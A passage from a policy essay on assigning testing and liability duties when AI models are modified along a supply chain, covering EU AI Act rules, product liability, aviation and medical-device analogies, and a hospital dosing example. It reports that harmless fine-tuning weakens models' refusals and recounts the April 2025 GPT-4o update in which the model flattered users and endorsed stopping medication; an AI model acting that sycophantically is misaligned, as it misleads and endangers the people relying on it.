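Whether many small updates add up to a large change depends on their directions. If each update moves the model a distance *s*, then *n* updates typically move it about *s*√*n* in total when their directions are unrelated, and *sn* when they all point the same way. After 25 updates, the total is about 5*s* in the first case and 25*s* in the second. Training on harmless data seems to push the model fairly consistently in a damaging direction, at least in the run that Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed.

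Bach and colleagues' results suggest that smaller steps help but are not enough. The researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn. With ordinary training, attacks on the models succeeded 37, 44 and 17 per cent of the time, averaged over the four stages. When the researchers left out the training examples that would have changed the parameters most, the rates fell to 10, 18 and 6 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the rates for two of the three models were about 2 and 3 per cent. The researchers also define drift at every stage by comparison with the original model, which is the baseline rule in mathematical form.

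All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, except for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used as a check. The Gemma model's harmful rate rose less, from 2.1 to an average of 8.5 per cent. Some models evidently withstand a series of updates better than others, but a provider has to measure the combined effect of the updates to know whether its model is one of them.

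### Compute in a chain of modifiers

A legal threshold, like a statistical test, can miss accumulated change. The European Commission's one-third rule compares the compute used for a single modification with the compute used for the original model. When several parties modify a model in turn, someone has to decide whether to add their compute together and which model counts as the original.

Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 0.3 *C*₀. The table shows each company's ratio under three possible readings.

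| What the rule compares | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own compute with that of the first model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The company's own compute with that of the model it received | 30% | 23% | 19% |
| All modifiers' compute so far with that of the first model | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The final model has had almost twice as much training as the first, but no company crosses the threshold unless the rule adds the companies' compute together. Comparing each change with the model that company received is the most lenient reading, because every modification raises the amount of compute the next company can add without crossing the threshold. If five companies each added just under a third of the compute already in the model, the total would grow by a factor of (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2, and none of them would become a provider.

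Adding the compute together fits the purpose of the rule better, since all the training affects a user of the final model, however many companies shared it. But it can make a company responsible because of what others did. If one modifier has used 30 per cent of *C*₀, the next would pass the threshold with 4 per cent. That company would also need to know how much compute its predecessor used, and it may have no contract that entitles it to the figure. It is also unclear whether the count starts again once somebody has become the provider of a new model. If it does, the third company in the table would be measured against 1.6 *C*₀ and fall back to 19 per cent.

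Thomson Reuters' two-step adaptation of an Alibaba model is one such chain. Either Alibaba's model or the intermediate one might count as the original for the final model. Thomson Reuters made both changes, so it at least knows how much compute each took.

For ordinary fine-tuning, it hardly matters which reading applies. The health-software firm in the earlier example used 1/250,000 of the original compute, so it would need more than 83,000 such fine-tunes to reach a third of that compute. Guo and colleagues' model lost nearly three-quarters of its safety score after five fine-tunes. Adding up compute could close a loophole for companies that do very large amounts of further training, but it would not detect the gradual loss of safeguards.

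### How older fields count changes

Many US manufacturers bring a medical device to market through a submission called a 510(k), which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises them when a later software change needs a new submission. According to a summary of the draft version by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), manufacturers should compare the device with the most recently cleared version each time they make a change, and assess the cumulative impact of all changes since then. The Digital Medicine Society similarly says that a new submission is due if the combined impact crosses the threshold.

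This is the baseline rule, with the last cleared device as the baseline. In the worked example, the manufacturer would compare update 5 with the version that scored 95 per cent. Another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory (2016), noted that under the draft a new submission should also describe earlier modifications that had not needed one. The reviewer can then see the whole series of changes. Each new clearance moves the baseline, so a device can still drift from one clearance to the next, but the FDA examines it each time.

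The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar problem as aircraft manufacturers increasingly modified old designs instead of starting new ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) gave this trend as the reason for a new rule, 14 CFR 21.101, which helps determine whether a changed aircraft must meet current safety standards or may keep to older ones. A manufacturer can generally use the older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant.

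The current eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the FAA to consider a change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. The condition about assumptions would suit AI systems well. For instance, connecting a model to documents could invalidate an audit that assumed the model would answer without them, even if the hospital added only a few files.

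According to FAA slides, an applicant must use a single approved configuration as its baseline and cannot combine parts from different models into an imaginary one. An AI company should not be able to do so either. For example, it should not take its safety results from the original developer's model and its accuracy results from a later fine-tune, because no single system produced both.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 under an amended version of the same type certificate. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. An international panel of aviation authorities later recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft.

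The rule about earlier design changes was already in force, but the duty to *consider* accumulated changes did not ensure that regulators understood their combined effect. The crashes had several causes, and a completely new certification might have missed the fault too. Still, AI regulators who rely on a list of past modifications could face the same problem, because a list can be complete even if nobody has tested how the changes work together.

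Large banks in the EU may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but they must get a supervisor's permission before making a material change to an approved model. Regulation 529/2014 forbids them to split one material change into several less material ones. If a bank is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the most material category that might apply.

A similar ban would stop an AI company from dividing one large fine-tune into a series of small ones to avoid an audit. It would not cover five updates that the company made for unrelated reasons, and it would not easily apply to a chain of separate companies with no common plan. A baseline comparison detects the accumulated effect in all these cases without requiring the auditor to prove intent.

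### Periodic reassessment

The EU AI Act has no explicit rule for adding small changes together. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system", in the singular, although it refers back to the initial conformity assessment. The definition can still cover accumulated changes if there is a numerical limit. If the provider in the worked example had promised at least 90 per cent safe answers, update 4 would affect compliance because it would take the system from 90.5 to 89 per cent, even though it lowered the rate no more than the other updates did. Without a limit, the provider could argue that each of the five updates was routine.

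In his paper for CERRE, Schnurr proposes periodically reassessing whether smaller updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would prevent his general exemption for routine updates from making the rules on substantial modification ineffective. He adds that regulators should weigh this benefit against the extra compliance burden.

That burden depends on what the reassessment involves. A full conformity assessment every year would be expensive, and a provider would have to pay for it even if its updates had changed nothing important. A cheaper version would rerun the audit's test prompts on the current system, compare the results with the stored baseline, and require a full assessment only if the difference was large. For the worked example, that means running 500 prompts and having people check some of the answers.

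A single comparison of this kind also measures the total change, which is much easier to detect than any one step. At the 5 per cent level, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, compared with a 64 per cent chance of at least one across 20 separate tests.

A yearly check is slow to catch gradual decline. A system that lost 1.5 points a month would be 18 points below its baseline by the time of the check. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic approval rule in between. For a language model that changes every month, the automatic rule would have to decide on most changes, and it would need to compare each one with the audited baseline.

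The AI Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Monitoring would probably reveal a rise in wrong doses, if nurses reported them. It is less likely to reveal that an assistant has stopped refusing dangerous requests, because nurses seldom make any, so a provider would have to test for that deliberately.

Reassessment would also have to cover the combined changes made by different organizations. If the health-software firm, the adapter vendor and the hospital each reviewed only their own changes, each would find only a few updates, and none would measure the total difference between the audited model and the assistant used on the ward.

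## Who should carry the duty after a change

A rule has to name someone to test the ward assistant as a whole, and an example of a failure makes it easier to judge who that should be. Suppose the hospital's old protocol gave a dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as 0.2 ml. The pharmacy's new protocol gives the same dose as 5,000 units. The vendor's adapter, which makes the assistant write in the style of hospital notes, shortens "units" to "U". A tired nurse reads "5000U" as 50,000 and prepares ten times the right dose.

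| Protocols | Answer without the adapter | Answer with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 ml | 0.2 ml |
| New | 5,000 units | 5000U |

Either change would have been harmless alone.

### Four grounds that point to different parties

A party might have to test the changed system, or answer for it, on any of four grounds:

- **It caused the change.** The error needed both the adapter and the new protocol, so this ground points to the vendor and the hospital.
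- **It controls the relevant part.** The hospital can restore the old files in minutes, and the health-software firm can withdraw the adapter from its product. The original developer can do neither.
- **It knows of the risk, or could find out.** The pharmacists know that "U" is a dangerous abbreviation but not that the assistant uses it. The vendor knows the adapter abbreviates but has never seen the protocols. The firm knew that its product contained the adapter and that hospitals would load their own documents, so it could have discovered the problem with a few test questions.
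- **It can afford the work.** The original developer is probably the richest company in the chain, and it had nothing to do with the error.

The answers depend on the type of failure. If the firm's fine-tuning had weakened the assistant's refusals, the firm would have caused the problem, the developer might know most about how fine-tuning does this, and the hospital could only switch the assistant off.

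This scattering is typical of AI supply chains. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how the models are used, but each lacks the other's knowledge. The companies in between customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, and often have less technical skill than the developer. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, but would also give the others duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a party can fairly be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In the heparin case, the firm comes closest to having both.

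A rule based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking, so the third ground must also cover what a party could have found out. A party can also gain knowledge later. In a 2013 case that Hacker and Holweg describe, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act against defamatory search suggestions once notified of them, even though its software produced them automatically.

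Saying that a company "can afford the work" may mean that it has the most money or that it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Economists of law call a company that fits the second meaning the *least-cost avoider*. Hacker and Holweg use this idea to justify duties for original developers, since one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream.

Making the original developer responsible for finding faults saves money only when the faults were in the original model. Suppose finding a given fault costs €20,000, and 1,000 companies modify the model. If the fault was in the original model, the developer can find it once for €20,000, while the modifiers might spend €20 million finding it separately. If the modifications introduce the faults, the developer would have to test all 1,000 versions, which would save nothing and require training data and documents that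 it doesn't have.

### Making one company answer for everything

The simplest rule makes the **original developer** responsible for whatever others do with its model. There are few such developers, they usually have money and experts, and a regulator can find them. Williams and colleagues list measures developers can take in advance, such as screening customers, monitoring fine-tuning, leaving a safety margin in risk assessments, and stating in the licence which modifications are dangerous. Many developers already claim to do some of this.

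But the rule does not work for the heparin error, because the developer could have prevented it only by foreseeing one company's abbreviations and another's choice of units. A developer liable for such errors would have good reason to ban modification or to watch its customers closely. Williams and colleagues warn of both, because bans would block useful products and monitoring could mean storing private conversations for long periods.

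China's system also places most of the duty on the first company. Under the country's 2023 interim measures, a company offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. A company whose service directly calls an already filed model, such as through an API, can instead complete a lighter registration with its local cyberspace office. This spares small companies from repeating an assessment of the same model. The lighter registration makes sense for an application that adds little more than an interface, but it is harder to justify for one that connects the model to a large document collection, because retrieval can greatly change a model's answers. A company that has retrained the model is no longer just calling it, so it should not assume that it qualifies for the lighter registration. The measures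 also exclude systems not offered to the public, which would probably exempt the ward assistant.

The opposite rule makes the **latest modifier** responsible for the whole system. The best argument for this rule is that only the latest modifier can test the combination people will use, because only it has the finished system, and that an injured patient or a regulator has just one party to look for.

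The EU AI Act largely follows this rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the provision that includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which another party becomes the provider:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
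- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all the provider's duties. The initial provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", though it normally has to help the new provider comply. The rules expressly let the parties allocate the duties differently by contract only in the trademark case.

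The trademark case rests on none of the four grounds, since a company can put its name on a system without changing it, understanding it or being able to fix it. Hacker and Holweg explain it by customers' trust in the name, and they think the same reasoning should apply to general-purpose models. In their view, a company that calls an assistant "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a provider, but could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT".

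They also read the third case strictly. They write that if an HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for a first screening, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if somebody checks the results by hand. On this reading, one employee could commit the whole company to a provider's duties without anyone noticing. Schnurr found similar office uses much harder to classify.

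In the ward example, the health-software firm would start as the provider because it sells the assistant for a high-risk purpose. If the new drug protocols fall outside the firm's plan and amount to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider of its own copy, while the firm remains responsible for the copies at other hospitals. The hospital would then need a conformity assessment for the entire system because a pharmacist replaced some files. That system includes a model the hospital did not train and an adapter it may not know about.

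The firm could exploit this by selling the assistant without documents and leaving each hospital to make the last, risky change. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and advise them to do so. If all but one succeed, the duty falls on the company with the weakest bargaining position, which may lack both the knowledge and the money to carry it out. Planned changes partly remedy this, because the firm remains the provider as long as the hospital's updates stay within a plan the firm has assessed.

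The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain, according to Schnurr. The guidelines could help most by explaining when ordinary configuration makes a customer a provider.

### Dividing the duty by change

A third rule makes each party responsible for its own change. This matches duties to control, and a company that makes a small change has little work to do. The AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. Recital 109 limits the duties that follow a modification to the modification itself. For example, the company that made it might add information about the new training data to the existing documentation.

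In practice, few of those who modify a model have even this duty. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says that a company whose fine-tuning falls well below the one-third compute threshold has no duties as a model provider.

The recital is unclear about who bears the limited duty. It might be only an original provider that modifies its own model, or anyone who modifies a model. Hacker and Holweg favour the wider reading because the narrower one could leave no one obliged to assess a modified model. If a company fine-tuned a powerful model on hate speech, for example, the original developer would not be responsible for training it had not done, the company would not count as a provider, and the resulting hateful chatbot would not be a high-risk system under the Act.

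Hacker and Holweg would also replace the current rule, under which a company that modifies a model takes on either all of a model provider's duties or none. A company making a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. One making a minor modification would only have to think through the consequences, document the change and follow ordinary liability law. Changing a system's document collection would usually count as minor. They argue that an outdated manual in the collection is a fault in the system around the model, and that liability law and the high-risk rules already give companies a reason to avoid it.

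To make divided responsibility work, they propose *federated compliance*:

1. The original developer tests the unmodified model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results.
2. The modifier repeats the same tests on its modified version.
3. The modifier also tests its version in the setting where people will use it.
4. The parties compare the results to find out where a fault came from.

If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. If the original model also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is responsible too. For example, suppose a company customises a chatbot that then discriminates between applicants for car insurance. If the unmodified model discriminates in the same way, the company may have to compensate the applicants but can recover the money from the developer.

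Language models give varying answers, so a single replay proves little. Suppose investigators put the question that led to an injury to both versions 100 times. The original model gives the harmful answer 5 times and the modified one 60 times. If the modification only added failures, the probability that it caused a given harmful answer is

(60 − 5) / 60 ≈ 92 per cent

Five failures are too many to treat the original model as faultless, but most of the responsibility clearly belongs to the modifier. A legal rule could also set a probability threshold. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that compensation schemes for radiation pay once exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness. In the calculation above, a modification would meet that threshold if it at least doubled the failure rate. The assumption behind the formula can fail, however,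 because fine-tuning may fix some of the original model's faults while adding new ones, and the total then understates the damage.

This method works less well in the heparin case. The assistant gives a correct and readable answer unless it has both the new protocols and the adapter. Each party can therefore test its own change against the earlier version and truthfully report no fault. The comparison shows that the combination is dangerous, but not which party should have tested it.

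Dividing the duty by change therefore needs a further rule that **whoever combines the parts for a particular use also tests the combination**. Here that is mainly the health-software firm, which chose the adapter and designed the product to take local documents, so it should have tried protocols written in several styles and units. The hospital would have the smaller task of testing each new set of protocols with the finished assistant, and would need the firm's test questions to do it. The vendor and the developer would test what they supply. Nobody would have to examine parts they cannot see, and someone would still test the assistant as a whole.

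### Joint liability and the Product Liability Directive

Under the fourth rule, *joint and several liability*, everyone who contributed to the harm is liable for all of it. An injured patient can claim the full amount from any one of the companies, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose a court awards the heparin patient €900,000 and holds the firm, the vendor and the hospital equally responsible. The patient claims the full amount from the firm. The firm can recover €300,000 from the hospital, but if the vendor is bankrupt, the firm has to cover the vendor's €300,000 share as well as its own. The patient is fully compensated without having to prove which layer of the system went wrong, and the firm has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

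Joint liability works badly when the companies have very different resources. A large developer whose model contributed 1 per cent of the risk may have to pay all the compensation if it is the only solvent defendant. A small adapter vendor could face a claim many times its annual revenue. The rule also doesn't specify who should run the tests. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI supply chains that uses health care as its example, separates compensating people for a harm from preventing it. A liability rule mainly provides compensation. It encourages testing only if companies expect claims, and each company may hope that another will test.

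The EU's new Product Liability Directive combines joint liability with elements of the other rules. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to implement it in national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Not all member states will meet that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

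The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and its makers can be liable without being at fault. Its main rules bear on each party in the hospital's chain:

- **A substantial modifier counts as a manufacturer** if it changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A hospital that modifies the assistant for its own wards could therefore qualify.
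- **The modifier is not liable for damage from the part it left unaffected.** The *EU product liability directive 101 chart* lists this exception.
- **The maker of a defective component is liable** along with the product's manufacturer, if the manufacturer controlled its integration and the component made the product defective. This could reach the adapter vendor.
- **A manufacturer that keeps control of the product remains liable for later defects**, such as those caused by its own updates. The consultancy IBF Solutions adds that such a manufacturer cannot excuse itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update.

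The exception for unaffected parts is easy to apply when a mechanic replaces a machine's motor. The firm would struggle to identify an unaffected part of a model it had fine-tuned. The hospital has a better case because its documents are separate files. It could say that the abbreviation came from the adapter, but the vendor could reply that the adapter worked as labelled and that the units came from the hospital. If a court held them jointly liable, the patient would not have to settle that argument. The vendor may have some protection afterwards, since the chart also lists limits on recovering money from micro and small manufacturers.

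After a substantial modification, the initial provider is no longer the provider of that copy under the AI Act, but the same company can still be liable under the directive, as the original manufacturer, for a defect that was there from the start. Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to share one definition of a substantial modification, so that a new provider would automatically count as a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for companies, but the definition is uncertain, and a hospital that misjudged whether a file update was substantial would be wrong under both laws.

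Even with a common definition, the directive would cover only death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss of their data. An applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool has to rely on national law and often has to prove fault. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over bringing AI liability rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gap with one of those members, Brando Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain.

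Hilbert proposes ways to share the cost when nobody can separate the contributions. One is the American Superfund scheme for polluted land, in which each contributing company is liable for its share and a company that claims to owe less must prove it. Others are a tax on each vaccine dose, which pays for injuries, and a common insurance fund for nuclear operators. About 60 per cent of the vaccine scheme's awards come from settlements in which the government never decides whether the vaccine caused the injury. A fund like this could compensate the heparin patient quickly. But charging every company the same levy, whether or not it tests its products, would weaken the incentive to test, so the levy would have to depend on each company's record.

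### Regulating modifiers directly or through developers

Liability takes effect after someone is hurt. A regulator that wants to act earlier can impose duties on modifiers or require original developers to manage what modifiers do. Williams and colleagues compare these two approaches.

Direct regulation lets an authority intervene against the company that created the risk. Without it, a developer forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. The main objection is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's service for using and customising OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and an authority could not inspect them all.

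Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Only the original developers would have binding duties, which would include considering likely modifications in their risk assessments. Regulators would then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate some modifiers too. Verified cases of such harm were scarce when the paper was written, partly because reports of misuse rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model.

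If direct regulation proves necessary, they suggest applying it only to a modifier of an already regulated model that meets one of two conditions:

- It significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- It has another reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk. Examples are a warning from the original developer, much greater ability in a dangerous field, or a large amount of compute.

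Such a modifier would register with the authority. It would then have to show either that the original safety argument still held or that the modifier had dealt with the new risk, for instance by adding safeguards.

The health-software firm would probably fall outside both conditions. Its training data were harmless, it used very little compute, and it did not intend to weaken any safeguard. If it never tested the assistant's refusals, it would not know that they had weakened. The developer could change this by warning its customers that even harmless fine-tuning may damage refusals. But any developer could truthfully say that, and if such a general warning were enough, almost every fine-tuner of a regulated model would have to register. The warning would therefore need to name particular kinds of change and the damage the developer had measured.

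The proposal is less flawed when judged by its own aim, which is to address unacceptable risks from powerful models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A test based on intent catches the worst offenders in those cases. An AI assistant on a hospital ward needs a duty that also covers those who modify it carelessly, and that duty fits better in medical-device and high-risk rules.

### What the duty does to prices

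The company that carries out a test may not end up bearing the cost, because it can raise its prices. For example, a developer that has to test its customers' models can charge them higher fees.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) is the closest formal analysis. In its model, one developer charges two competing firms for fine-tuning and for later use of the fine-tuned models, which stay on the developer's servers. The firms pay to prepare their data, and the developer pays for the computing. Qian and colleagues calculate how three policies affect the companies' profits and *consumer surplus*, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay.

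| Policy | Effect on consumers | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| More price competition between the firms | Gain only if computing or data costs are high | Both the developer and the firms can gain |
| Subsidies for computing | Gain only if those costs are low | Both the developer and the firms can gain |
| More competition on quality | Always gain | The developer gains and the firms lose |

Price competition can reduce investment in fine-tuning, because a firm that has to lower its prices earns less from improving its product. It could also reduce safety testing, because a firm that can't recover the cost of a test through its prices has a reason to do as little testing as the law allows.

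The third row is the most relevant to audits, because published audit results would push firms to compete on quality by helping buyers compare products. If the model's result also held for audits, consumers and the developer would benefit, while the firms that did the testing would earn less. That would be a reason to make the developer share the cost of testing, for example by running the standard tests on every model it fine-tunes for a customer.

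This result is only suggestive, because the economic model contains no accidents, audits or liability, and it defines quality as how much buyers value the product. A buyer may not notice weakened refusals. Competition from a second developer might also remove the gains that the single developer keeps in the model. The analysis does not cover firms that download an AI model and run it themselves, as the hospital's supplier did.

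Laws can also require less work from small companies. Hacker and Holweg would let those that customise ready-made models use templates, codes of conduct and a simple search for likely consequences. But they would leave liability unchanged, because harm such as an overdose is just as serious when a small company causes it.

### When the developer cannot take the model back

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the grounds for assigning responsibility are most divided among different parties. The developer may have the most money and know the model best, but it has no control after release. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the duties they would give developers are impractical for open models.

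A licence is a weak substitute for a legal duty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers of commercial models restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning and require modifiers to reimburse them for fines that the modifiers cause. For an open model, such terms could disqualify the developer from the AI Act's open-source exemption, even if they are meant to make the model safer, because the exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a critique of this part of the Act, also finds that the Act's treatment of open-source models and fine-tuning may create loopholes.

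The developer controls the decision to release the model, so its duty has to apply before release. A safety margin is not enough, because even ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. The developer can fine-tune the model in several common ways before release, measure how much each one weakens the model's safeguards, and publish the results with the weights. A modifier that ignored a specific warning would then find it hard to claim it didn't know the risk.

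People disagree about how much responsibility the developer should keep after others change its model. Hilbert argues that responsibility for an open model could move towards those who deploy and use it if the developer has given adequate warnings, which would leave room for open-source innovation. Others object that a developer that publishes weights knows somebody will remove the safeguards. Hacker and Holweg point out that general liability law can require manufacturers to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, and cite a 1995 Ohio judgment. The strength of this objection depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. If it could help someone build a weapon, a warning offers almost no protection, because the dangerous user is the one who will ignore it, so the developer has to be responsible for having released the model. If the risk is that a medical product built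 on the model leads to wrong doses on a ward, the company that builds the product can act on a warning, and it is reasonable to expect it to.

Open weights do make it easier to compare a modified model with the original, because anyone can keep a copy of the original and run the two side by side. A company that rents a model may be unable to do this because the developer has retired the version it started from. Hacker and Holweg want developers to voluntarily deposit reference copies, which users of open weights already have. If a developer did not deposit one, the law would presume that its original model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise.

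Many people who modify open models are also hard to hold liable. An adapter may come from an anonymous account with no company, insurance or known country behind it. The Product Liability Directive does not cover open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares an adapter would normally have no liability under it, although a manufacturer that builds the adapter into a product would. A levy like the one on vaccines would be hard to collect on downloaded copies of open models because nobody sells them, but a government could charge the companies that sell products built on them.

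In the hospital's case, the duty therefore falls to the health-software firm. It chose a model that nobody could recall and an adapter whose maker might disappear, and it sold the combination for use on patients. If the firm cannot afford to test that combination, it should not sell it. A developer that offers testing and support under contract may be the cheaper supplier.

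## What the parties must tell one another

The health-software firm can test the ward assistant properly only if it knows what the other parties have tested and changed. The original developer may have run its audit only in English, or with filters that the firm never received. If the developer publishes only an overall score, the firm doesn't know which tests to repeat and has no baseline for its own results. The developer may also have learned from other customers that medical fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, but it can't warn the firm unless it knows the firm is using the model.

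Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that the provider of a high-risk system knows how the parts interact in its product, while its suppliers know about coming updates and newly discovered risks. Some information, such as old test results, can be shared on request. But the provider can't ask about an update it doesn't know is coming, so the supplier has to announce it without being asked.

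### Three duties in the AI Act

| Provision | Who must inform whom | In the hospital's chain | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | The provider of a general-purpose model informs companies that build on it | The developer informs the firm | Open-source models without systemic risk |
| Article 25(2) | A system's initial provider informs the new one | The firm informs the hospital, if the hospital becomes a provider | Systems whose provider has ruled out high-risk use |
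| Article 25(4) | Suppliers agree in writing what they will give the provider of a high-risk system | The developer and the adapter vendor inform the firm | Free, open-source components other than general-purpose models |

**Article 53(1)(b)**, which already applies, requires documentation that helps other companies understand what a model can and cannot do. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, architecture and type of training data, but not safety test results. The firm could therefore receive everything on the list without learning what the audit measured. Orrick notes that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to update their documentation for new versions. Schnurr considers the code's standard form a good starting point for providers of high-risk systems, though they may need more than it contains.

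Article 25(2) applies when another company takes over as a system's provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, the European Commission's online edition lists what the initial provider must supply where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The failure modes may be the most useful to an auditor because they show where to look first.

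The initial provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr asks where such a statement has to appear, and whether the provider must support it with technical barriers. If a line in the terms of service is enough, most sellers of general-purpose assistants have good reason to include one. A customer that ignored the line would have to assess a high-risk system without help from the company that knows it best. The health-software firm probably couldn't use this exception against the hospital, because its ward assistant is already a high-risk system.

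Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr therefore finds it unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk use must still help when someone builds its system into a high-risk product. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk use unless they market their products for it or knowingly accept it.

The open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so, read literally, the law requires the firm to have a written agreement with the developer of the model it downloaded. A developer whose model has thousands of derivatives can't negotiate with everyone who made one. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. That is workable, but the firm would get only what the developer chose to publish. Microsoft, one of the companies that supported the CERRE series, is the kind of large supplier that would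 benefit from a narrow duty. A better compromise would be to require developers of downloadable models to publish their safety tests and known failures once, for everybody.

Schnurr also proposes passing information along existing contracts, with each supplier collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system may not know who its more distant suppliers are. A chain of contracts needs fewer agreements, but each link can lose information. If each of three companies passes on nine warnings in ten, about 73 per cent (0.9³) reach the end.

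The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Both provisions are among the postponed high-risk rules and do not apply yet.

### No duty to tell the original provider

All three duties require suppliers to give information to their customers. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a modification. Some new providers must register their systems in an EU database, but registration does not alert the original provider. The July amendment added to what the original provider must hand over but left this gap open.

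A company can therefore stop being the provider of a copy of its system without knowing it. Suppose 20 hospitals use the firm's assistant, and one of them has rewritten its standing instructions. The firm checks 1,000 answers from each hospital and finds 2 errors at each of the other 19 and 40 at the one that made the change:

| Hospitals | Answers checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
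| 19 with the original version | 19,000 | 38 | 0.2% |
| 1 with the modified version | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| All 20 | 20,000 | 78 | 0.39% |

If the firm's limit is 1 per cent and it checks only the total, it will miss the problem at the hospital. If it does notice the problem, it may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software. Deployers have to report serious incidents to the provider, so the firm might first hear about the new instructions after a patient has been hurt.

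When a modification to a general-purpose model is too small to create a new model, Orrick reads the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, although the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider anything. On that reading, the provider could be responsible for documenting a fine-tune it does not know about. Hacker and Holweg's wider reading of the Act, which requires the modifier to document its own change, makes more sense.

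Original providers can't easily find out for themselves how others use their systems. A company that sells access through an interface may have too many customers to follow, and even one with few customers may see little of what they do with the system. The developer of a downloaded model can't see what users do with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes by the original developer can cause as much trouble further down the chain. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found the model sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad decisions. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey, ChatGPT's answer included "I am so proud of you". OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

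OpenAI later explained that it had made several changes to the training, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy.

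OpenAI could not have warned its customers about a fault that it had not recognised. Advance notice would have helped only customers who had time to run their own tests and happened to test for flattery. Keeping the old version was more useful, because OpenAI could return to it. Companies that built on a dated version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold separately through its API, could also keep using the model they had tested.

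### What 143 changelogs show

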